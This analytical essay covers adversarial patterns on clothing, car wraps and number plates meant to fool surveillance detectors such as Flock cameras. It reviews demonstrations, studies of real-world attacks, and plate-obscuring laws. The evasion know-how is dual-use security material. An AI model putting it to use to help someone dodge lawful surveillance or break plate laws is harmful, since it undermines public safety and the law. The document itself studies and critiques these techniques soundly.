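In 2019 Simen Thys and two colleagues at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, computed a colourful patch to fool YOLOv2, an object detector from 2016. People could print the patch and hang it around their necks. Futurism reported that it hid test subjects from cameras that use object-recognition software, but YOLOv2 was a public model, not a surveillance product.

Researchers from Northeastern University, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab then designed a T-shirt pattern meant to keep working as the cloth folds. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems blind spots*, a wearer walked straight towards an iPhone for five to ten seconds, and the shirt fooled YOLOv2 63% of the time and Faster R-CNN 52% of the time. If those percentages are shares of video frames, YOLOv2 still detected the wearer in more than a third of the frames, and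 detection in a single frame may be enough for surveillance.

VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that researchers at Microsoft, Harvard, Swarthmore and Citizen Lab judged most of the published attacks impractical. Advocates had asked these researchers about using the techniques where a failure could lead to prison.

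Detectors have improved since then, but street cameras don't necessarily run the newest ones. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* by the blogger rawveg (2026), Flock Safety's cameras run a detector from the YOLOv5 family, which first appeared in 2020. It comes from the same line of models as YOLOv2, Thys's target, but a patch computed for YOLOv2 may well fail on it.

### Eleven models, but not one pattern

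Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, unveiled a project called noRecognition at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports his claim that he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

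Swearingen told Fast Company in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he had beaten every model he tested but was still searching for a single pattern that works on many at once. He has not claimed that one pattern beats eleven models. The tests were also digital.

The eleven models also do different jobs. A second-hand summary of the project's research, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), lists five that detect people, four that find faces and two that compare faces. One of the five came from the software of a commercial camera, which makes it more informative than the public models. According to rawveg, Swearingen took apart the model file that Flock ships on its cameras. An attacker with that file doesn't need the pattern to transfer from a surrogate model, at least until Flock changes the software.

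According to hamradio.my, patterns covering a whole garment prevented detection by the camera's model in 148 of 240 simulated trials (61.7%), and in 90% of trials on a public version of YOLOv5. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment that covers the same parts of the body, to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body. Few other tests of wearable patterns have such a control. But the summary gives no score for the black garment on the camera's model, so it is unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern itself. A busy ordinary print, such as a floral shirt, would also have been a stricter control than plain black.

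Suppose the simulated rate held for real cloth and a real camera, and that each camera's result was independent of the others. A person who walked past five cameras running that model would then escape all five with probability

$$0.617^5 \approx 0.09$$

Evading three cameras out of five still helps someone who only wants companies to collect less data about them. It helps much less for a protester who could go to prison if footage from one camera shows they were there.

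### The wrapped Toyota

Swearingen also worked with Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, to wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern and test it on one of Flock's cameras. According to TechSpot, he told TechCrunch in August that the test had proved the pattern effective. Donut Media's video, released around the start of September, showed a narrower success.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages of the test. Without a wrap, the camera's software was over 90% confident it was seeing a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to lower it past that threshold. With the pattern over the car's body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the wrap seemed to have no effect. Carscoops attributes this to other cues the camera uses, such as the wheels and the car's heat. The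 team then covered the windows as well, and the camera didn't trigger.

If the camera really saves nothing below its threshold, this was a system-level success against a product that American police use. The security blogger Graham Cluley explains that the wrap left the number plate uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal. But Flock's software could not read the plate without a saved photograph.

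The test doesn't show that the pattern kept the camera from detecting the car. Covering the windows added more of the pattern but also hid the glass, which helps make a car recognizable. Carscoops reports no run with plain vinyl over the same surfaces or with an ordinary car cover, and either might have worked too. It also doesn't report how many times the fully wrapped car drove past, which matters because a camera can take several pictures of each car and a single detection defeats the wrap. The Flock camera that hackers copied in 2026 had logged an average of about 32 images per vehicle, though some vehicles may have passed it many times.

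Even if the wrap works every time, few people could use it. The driver can't see out of the covered windows, wrapping a car is expensive and slow, and Carscoops notes that anyone could pick the car out by eye.

### Shirts in Berlin and on Etsy

Clothing is cheaper and more practical than a car wrap. In Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert made a button-down shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of Weckert's camera while a large screen showed a green box labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler took it away.

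A shirt held up like this faces the camera, has fewer folds than a worn shirt, and hides the wearer's torso. Koebler doesn't describe holding up an ordinary shirt for comparison, so part of the effect may have come from hiding the torso.

The camera was Weckert's own and ran YOLO. He had designed the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin underground station. He objects that such cameras can detect someone lying on the ground, which could bring the police to homeless people. But the police haven't said which software they use, so Weckert can't say whether the shirt works there. He chose YOLO because many cameras run some version of it. He plans a new pattern for each new version, but a wearer who doesn't know what software a camera runs can't tell which pattern to wear.

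The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reports the widest test of clothing on sale. The reviewer set up a home security camera from Imou, a popular consumer brand in Europe, to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human, and walked past it without protection as a baseline. The camera then missed the reviewer in all four products from Yelo Pomelo and in every garment from AntiAI Clothing. The camera's maker had no part in the test, and the missing alerts make this a system-level success.

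The test also used one person and one camera, and the baseline didn't include an ordinary patterned garment. None of the clothes worked when the reviewer tested them against a program that recognises human poses. That program detects how the body is arranged, which a printed shirt leaves largely visible.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater". He argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested garment could stop working when the software changes. The Imou result shows that some garments work on at least one real product. But Schneier's second objection still applies, because camera makers can update their software without telling the people in front of the cameras.

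### Missed by the detector, visible in the footage

A person can escape detection by software and still be easy to identify. Many surveillance cameras record continuously, and their software marks people and vehicles so that operators can get alerts or search the footage later. If a pattern on a shirt defeats the detector, the camera still records the wearer, and anyone who watches the footage will see a person in a shirt with an unusual pattern. The Yaris test was different because a camera that saves pictures only after a detection would save none if the detector failed.

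The wearer's face is usually uncovered too. Swearingen told the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* that person detection and face recognition are different problems. A face-recognition system finds a face in the picture, aligns it, turns it into measurements and compares those with a database. It can do this without a separate program to detect the whole body. The Mozilla Foundation review tested glasses that block or reflect the infrared light some cameras use to map faces. They stopped an iPhone from recognising the reviewer's face, but the Imou camera still sent its "human detected" alert.

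Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, distinguish two ways a face recognition system can fail. It can fail to find the face (a detection failure), or find it but not match it to the right person (a recognition failure). The team asked what professional designers would do to avoid recognition if they knew nothing about how the software works. They came up with 120 ideas and tested 50 in the laboratory, where 19 succeeded. They then turned these into seven disguises that someone with basic craft skills could make.

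Fourteen people wore the disguises past cameras in a corridor, in a hall and at a control gate. The face recognition software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so a disguise that seemed to work there might have succeeded because of the camera's position. The larger test, with 39 people of different ethnicities, used only the gate. The researchers say that carefully computed digital changes work well in the literature, but that those studies don't capture the conditions of live face recognition. Their laboratory results suggest that someone who wants to avoid face recognition has options that require no computation.

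Face recognition also improved during the project, which ran from 2021 to 2024. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2018 British police trial in which 8 of the system's 42 matches were correct, and a 2022 study on London streets in which a newer system identified 89% of the participants. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of matches that were correct and the second is the share of known people the system found. But a garment that doesn't cover the face is unlikely to prevent identification by a system that finds 89% of the people it is looking for.

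Distinctive clothing can make a person easier to find. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that police had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people, including a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". A patterned shirt that defeats the detector might not come up in such a search, but if it fails on even one camera, the police have a description that fits hardly anyone else. The noRecognition garments make this worse because, according to Fast Company, each one carries a pattern generated for a single person. Anyone who connects the pattern with its buyer could use the shirt to identify that person.

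Drivers face a similar problem. Schneier (2026) points out in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* that Flock's system can track vehicles without a plate. Hiding the plate may not help much if the car is unusual.

### Altered number plates and the law

Drivers who want to avoid plate readers can target the plate directly. Charles (2026), in *YouTuber Invents Device That Makes License Plates Disappear When Passing Flock Cameras*, reports on a device for this and the serious legal questions it raises. Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber, has made adversarial stickers for plates, which he showed in the Donut Media video. Carscoops found them much less obvious than a wrapped car.

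Hiding a license plate from everyone with a device has the same effect as covering it with mud. A true adversarial patch is a sticker that confuses software but leaves the plate readable to people, so those nearby may notice nothing wrong.

State laws were mostly written to keep plates readable by people and older cameras, but some also cover software. The Texas Transportation Code prohibits unauthorised stickers that interfere with the readability of a plate's letters or numbers. A driver might argue that a plate is readable if a police officer can read it. Some researchers have moved the adversarial pattern to a frame around the plate, partly because of the Texas rule on stickers. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes makes it harder to defend a pattern on the grounds that people can still read the plate or that the pattern is on a frame. It applies to any material "onto or around" a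 plate that interferes with its legibility, its detectability or the ability to record its details. Since October 2025, a knowing violation has been a criminal misdemeanour.

Under these laws, drivers who alter their plates lose one of the main advantages of wearable patterns, which is that the wearer can say a patterned shirt is just a shirt. A computed sticker on the plate is illegal in Florida, and the sticker itself is evidence of the offence. Cluley notes that it is still unclear whether covering the bodywork in such a pattern might also become an offence.

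### What people do to the cameras

Opponents of Flock have also targeted the cameras themselves. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes people trying methods from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports on vandalism and on a gentler method. A few times a week, Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, uses a long snow-clearing pole to hold a bright yellow sign with a campaign website's address in front of a Flock camera near his house.

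The table compares these methods with patterns. The entries on what the camera records follow from how each method works. The legal entries are general because the law varies by place.

| Method | What the camera can still record | Who benefits | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned clothing | The wearer, usually including the face | The wearer | Low |
| Patterned car wrap, windows covered | The car and its plate, if anything triggers the camera | The driver | Unsettled for the pattern; blocked windows may be an offence |
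| Altered or hidden plate | The car, but perhaps not a readable plate | The driver | High in states with laws like Florida's |
| Sign held in front of the lens | The sign | Everyone who passes | Uncertain |
| Breaking or removing the camera | Nothing | Everyone who passes | High |

O'Rourke's sign works on any model and needs no testing, and he can see that it blocks the camera's view. Unlike a patterned shirt, it protects everyone on the road. But it stops working when he goes home, and it can't help someone who has to pass dozens of cameras on the way to work. A patterned shirt would suit that person better if it were reliable. Vandalizing cameras protects people for longer than the sign does, but it risks arrest.

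### Demonstrations, protest and real use

The Yaris test was a demonstration, meant to find out whether a wrap could fool the camera and to make a video. Nobody was trying to get anywhere unnoticed. Weckert's shirt is partly a protest. He told Koebler that he wanted to teach people about surveillance and show them they have ways to resist it. O'Rourke's sign is a protest too, though it also blocks the camera.

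People who buy patterned clothing are the most likely to be using adversarial patterns in practice. The noRecognition crowdfunding campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had raised $194,103 by 4 September, according to rawveg, from 1,138 backers who gave an average of about $170. The total comes from a blog, but it is consistent with the Shared Security Podcast's figure of more than $130,000 on 31 August. Yelo Pomelo told the Mozilla Foundation that it had made 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, though some of those products weren't designed to confuse recognition software. Prices in the review ranged from $8 for a mask to $770 for the most expensive garment from the label Cap_able.

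These sales show that people want to avoid surveillance and will pay for clothing that might help, but not how often buyers wear it near cameras or whether they mean to hide or to make a point. Critics quoted in the Mozilla Foundation review think the clothing does more to raise awareness than to change surveillance, and many advocates of the clothing also consider awareness central. Customer satisfaction would be weak evidence that the clothes work, because buyers rarely find out whether a camera's software detected or identified them.

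## What the scarcity of documented attacks shows

Researchers have been printing adversarial patches since 2017, so if the patches were a realistic threat, there should by now be some record of people using them outside research. Sales of clothing with adversarial patterns don't count as a record of attacks.

The number of documented attacks depends on the definition. On a strict definition, an attack counts if someone computed a pattern to cause an error and used it against a deployed system for their own ends rather than to test the system, even if the attack failed. The cases in this table come close, but none fully meets that definition.

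| Case | Pattern computed to cause an error | Deployed system | Attacker's own end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's test of a face-identification service | Yes | Yes | No, a test |
| Printed patch on a hat, against face recognition | Yes | No | No, research |
| Car wrap shown to a Flock camera | Yes | Yes | No, a demonstration |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | No, imitations of real faces | Yes | Yes |
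| Altered pornographic advertisements | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | No | Probably | Yes |

### Catalogues of attacks

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 42 "real-world case studies" in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Many of these are researchers' demonstrations, not crimes. For example, cases 35 to 41 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) all concern assistants and agents built on language models, and researchers carried out the attack in six of the seven. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has added a filter for each technique's maturity. The grades are Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized, which roughly mean that the technique could work, that someone has shown it working, and that attackers have used it.

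*Case Studies Page*, an early list of the catalogue's cases, has eleven entries. Two involve fooling a face-recognition system through its camera, and one of those is MITRE's own test. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, MITRE's team used a valid account with a commercial face-identification service, computed a patch on a surrogate model using expectation over transformation, and evaded the service with a physical version of the patch. This case would have met the definition if the team had been criminals.

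The other entry is a real crime, which MITRE describes as an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition, with losses of over $77 million. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, explain that the attackers stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to make the faces respond as a live person would. They then invoiced the Chinese government under the stolen identities. The face-recognition software matched each fake face to the person it depicted, as designed, but the system wrongly accepted the face as live. The fraudsters had a strong motive and considerable skill, and they chose impersonation over a patch.

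For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points to several incidents there tagged as deliberate, so the database covers more than accidents. But the search is now about four years old, and the database contains only what someone noticed and reported.

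### Altered advertisements

Criminals have altered pictures to get them past image-recognition software. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about 4.04 million images from two Chinese sites, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and searched them for pornographic advertisements designed to evade filters. Their program kept images with text or a QR code, because advertisers have to give customers a contact. It then checked each person in the picture separately for sexual content, since an advertisement has to leave some of that content recognizable to attract customers. Finally, it ran four existing detectors, including Google's and Yahoo's, and kept the images that at least one of them missed.

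The search found over 4,000 altered advertisements, or about one image in a thousand. Of these, 35.6% got past all four detectors. The detectors' overall miss rate would be lower, because the program had already discarded every image that all four caught. One campaign used 1,325 of the images to promote sexual apps.

The advertisers had added noise or texture, blurred the picture, or turned it grey to remove the skin colours that detectors use. People could plainly see these changes, and none of them requires a model. Simple effects of this kind also outperformed many computed attacks in Alecci and colleagues' tests. The advertisers were attacking deployed systems for money, but apparently without computing their changes. They may now have a reason to compute them, because Nie and colleagues have shown that computed changes can get unsafe pictures past leading commercial models.

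These advertisements were on public websites, but finding them took a program written for that purpose. Before 2019, someone could easily have taken the lack of published examples as evidence that few such advertisements existed.

### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselage. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's statement as confirmation of the tyres' purpose.

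Moore's remark is weaker evidence than that title suggests. As quoted in SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" without mentioning a particular weapon. Russia has not explained the tyres, and Business Insider notes that some observers thought they were shields. In an earlier analysis, The War Zone suggested that they could break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that find targets by matching images. Such a missile might not use a trained model, since it can compare the view below with a stored picture without a neural network.

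If the tyres were meant to confuse software, they resemble the video pirates' cropping, since both are crude, visible changes that require no knowledge of the model. Nobody outside the two armies seems to know whether the tyres worked.

Computed camouflage in the war in Ukraine would be much harder to identify. A photograph of a painted vehicle doesn't show whether a program designed the pattern, and an army whose pattern worked would want to keep it secret. An army may also get white-box access more easily than most attackers, because a crashed drone could contain the model that guided it.

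### What practitioners see attackers doing

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues investigated this using data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The tricks the researchers found had been known for decades, and they have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages from the study.

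The sample excludes the attacks most relevant to this question. If an attacker had computed a page that worked well against the detector, the detector would have confidently classified it as harmless, and the page would not have been among the 9,000. The study is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses new methods, though it is good evidence that old tricks still work.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how long an attack takes. None of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019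 to 2021 counted people's time, and only three gave any cost in money.

Their third case was Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. A spammer has to get past all of them, so fooling one model may achieve nothing, as with a car that has a tracker and a memory for signs. The result also doesn't appear at once.

When asked in their presentation whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues said they could not prove it yet. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can work without gradients by making random changes, keeping the best result and repeating. The resulting pattern is still computed, so even proof that attackers avoid gradients would not show that they avoid adversarial examples.

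In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box access to network intrusion detectors highly unrealistic, because companies run them internally and outsiders can't query them. This argument applies only partly to cameras. Outsiders may not know which vision model a street camera uses, but anyone can put a pattern in front of the camera.

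### How much access companies really give

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues measured how often outsiders have the access that published attacks assume. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who work with AI what a third party could see or change in one of their projects. About 9% of respondents worked in the car industry or for its suppliers.

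Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that outsiders could attack with full knowledge of the model. The figure rose to 34.6% when full knowledge was not required. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders can make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Number of queries | Published attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
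|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The remaining respondents did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes a moderate number of queries, while companies tend to allow either very few or an unlimited number. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of the systems (the last three rows combined) allow at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks.

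The survey covers every kind of AI, so it can't show how exposed cameras are. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs to their systems but not see the outputs, which is the situation most like that of a street camera. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this situation, in which an attacker has to rely on transfer.

### The case for ordinary safeguards

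Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies don't need models that resist adversarial examples. They examined eight supposedly real cases, mostly from ATLAS, leaving out those that relied only on human effort or lacked a second source. They then looked for six possible weaknesses in each case:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.
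- Security measures outside machine learning would largely have prevented it.
- It took place only in an academic setting.
- Researchers tried it on a realistic or real system, without malice.
- Researchers reported it to the company, which then acted.

The hat is the only one of the eight cases that involves a patch, a printed sticker that researchers designed to stop a system from recognising the wearer's face. Raff and colleagues object that it worked much less well on other models and that an obvious sticker alerts guards that the wearer has something to hide. Only two of the eight cases involved people acting for their own ends. These were the tax fraud and the alleged copying of Google's search results by Microsoft's Bing, which Google accused Microsoft of and Microsoft denied.

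Some of the six weaknesses are more serious than others. Three of the cases involved flaws that outsiders had reported to the company, and Raff and colleagues accept that attackers can exploit such flaws and have a reason to. A threat can be real even if researchers find the flaw before criminals do. In one of these cases, researchers took apart an antivirus program that anyone could install at home. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in that case. Home cameras are similar because their owners can also take them apart.

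The economic part of the argument compares an ordinary model with a robust one. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Let $c_n$ be the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of a successful attack. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

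$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1 - p)\,z$$

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = pA$. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust version is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

In the *REAP* tests on road signs, adversarial training raised YOLOF's error rate on unpatched signs from 18.5% to 21.0%, so $A$ is 81.5% and $z$ is 2.5 points. By a rough estimate, if a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, about 3% of signs would have to carry a patch before the training reduced total harm, which is far more than anyone has suggested. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm, one sign in about 3,000 would be enough. The formula overstates the benefit of the training, because the trained YOLOF still failed on most signs with large patches. For the other two detectors, training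 lowered the error rate on unpatched signs, so it helped even without attacks.

The safeguards that Raff and colleagues recommend suit online services better than cameras. For example, a company can require a credit card from customers who submit pictures, which isn't practical for people walking past a camera. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly argues that researchers have been too lenient with attackers, because evasion comes in the middle of a longer cyberattack that traditional security could interrupt. Someone with a printed patch can skip the earlier stages, since a camera accepts input from anyone in view.

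Other safeguards do carry over. Developers can add rules that don't depend on the model, such as checking a sign against a map, and retrain the model regularly so that old patterns stop working. They can also have people check a random sample of images. If none of $n$ sampled images contains an attack, the true share is probably below $3/n$ (95% confidence), so 3,000 clean images would put it below 0.1%. But a camera that saves only what it detects keeps no image of a person whose pattern hid them from it, so checking saved images would miss that attack.

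Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They expect the risk to grow, arguing that as companies block easier kinds of attack, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left.

### Rare, unnoticed, unreported or still to come

Few attacks may be documented because few occur. People who want to fool or stop these systems can usually use something simpler, such as a traffic cone, a blur filter or a stolen photograph. The low success rates of patches on products unfamiliar to the attacker also suggest that attacks are rare.

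Attacks may also go unnoticed, because a wrong label looks the same whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems.

There is some direct evidence that companies notice attacks and don't publicise them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and asked about incidents the media hadn't covered. Some respondents reported attacks that made a model err, though these were less common than ordinary security problems. These reports show that the public record is incomplete, but not that any of the missing cases involved a patch.

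Finally, attackers may be waiting for targets worth attacking. A patch that fools one model becomes more valuable when that model runs in thousands of cars or cameras. If this explains the scarcity, the lack of cases so far is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare over the next few years.

### How much the silence is worth

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before anyone checks the record, that people are using patches against a certain kind of system. Let $d$ be the probability that such use, if it exists, would have left a public record by now. If there is no record, the probability of use becomes

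$$\frac{\pi\,(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

If no attacks have been documented, the probability that they are happening anyway is the probability that attacks are happening undocumented, divided by the total probability of finding no record, whether or not attacks are happening. For example, finding no record lowers the probability of attacks from 50% to 9% if there is a 90% chance that their use would be documented, but only to 44% if that chance is 20%.

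| Probability of use beforehand | No record, $d$ = 90% | No record, $d$ = 50% | No record, $d$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 76% |

The value of $d$ depends heavily on how many attacks there are. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. With 100 attacks, the chance that at least one becomes public is 87%, but with ten it is only 18%. The lack of documented attacks is therefore much better evidence against widespread use than against a handful of attacks.

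Attacks meant to make cars crash resemble the 90% case, because investigators would study the car's recordings and visit the junction, where the patch might still be on the sign. The probability beforehand is also low, since few people have a motive and those who do have easier methods. The top left of the table therefore fits best. A false speed limit that appears on a dashboard for a few seconds is different, because most drivers would blame a glitch.

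People tend to discover fraud when money goes missing, as happened at the tax office. Evading a face-recognition watchlist leaves no such trace. A consumer drone's operator would see it fly towards the umbrella, but someone using a drone to stalk a person has good reason not to report it.

Surveillance cameras resemble the 20% case, because even the wearer rarely learns whether a pattern worked. Many people want to avoid these cameras, and some already own clothes with such patterns, so the prior probability should be well above 50%, which puts this use near the bottom right of the table. For military camouflage, $d$ may be close to zero while a war lasts, in which case the lack of public cases barely changes the probability.
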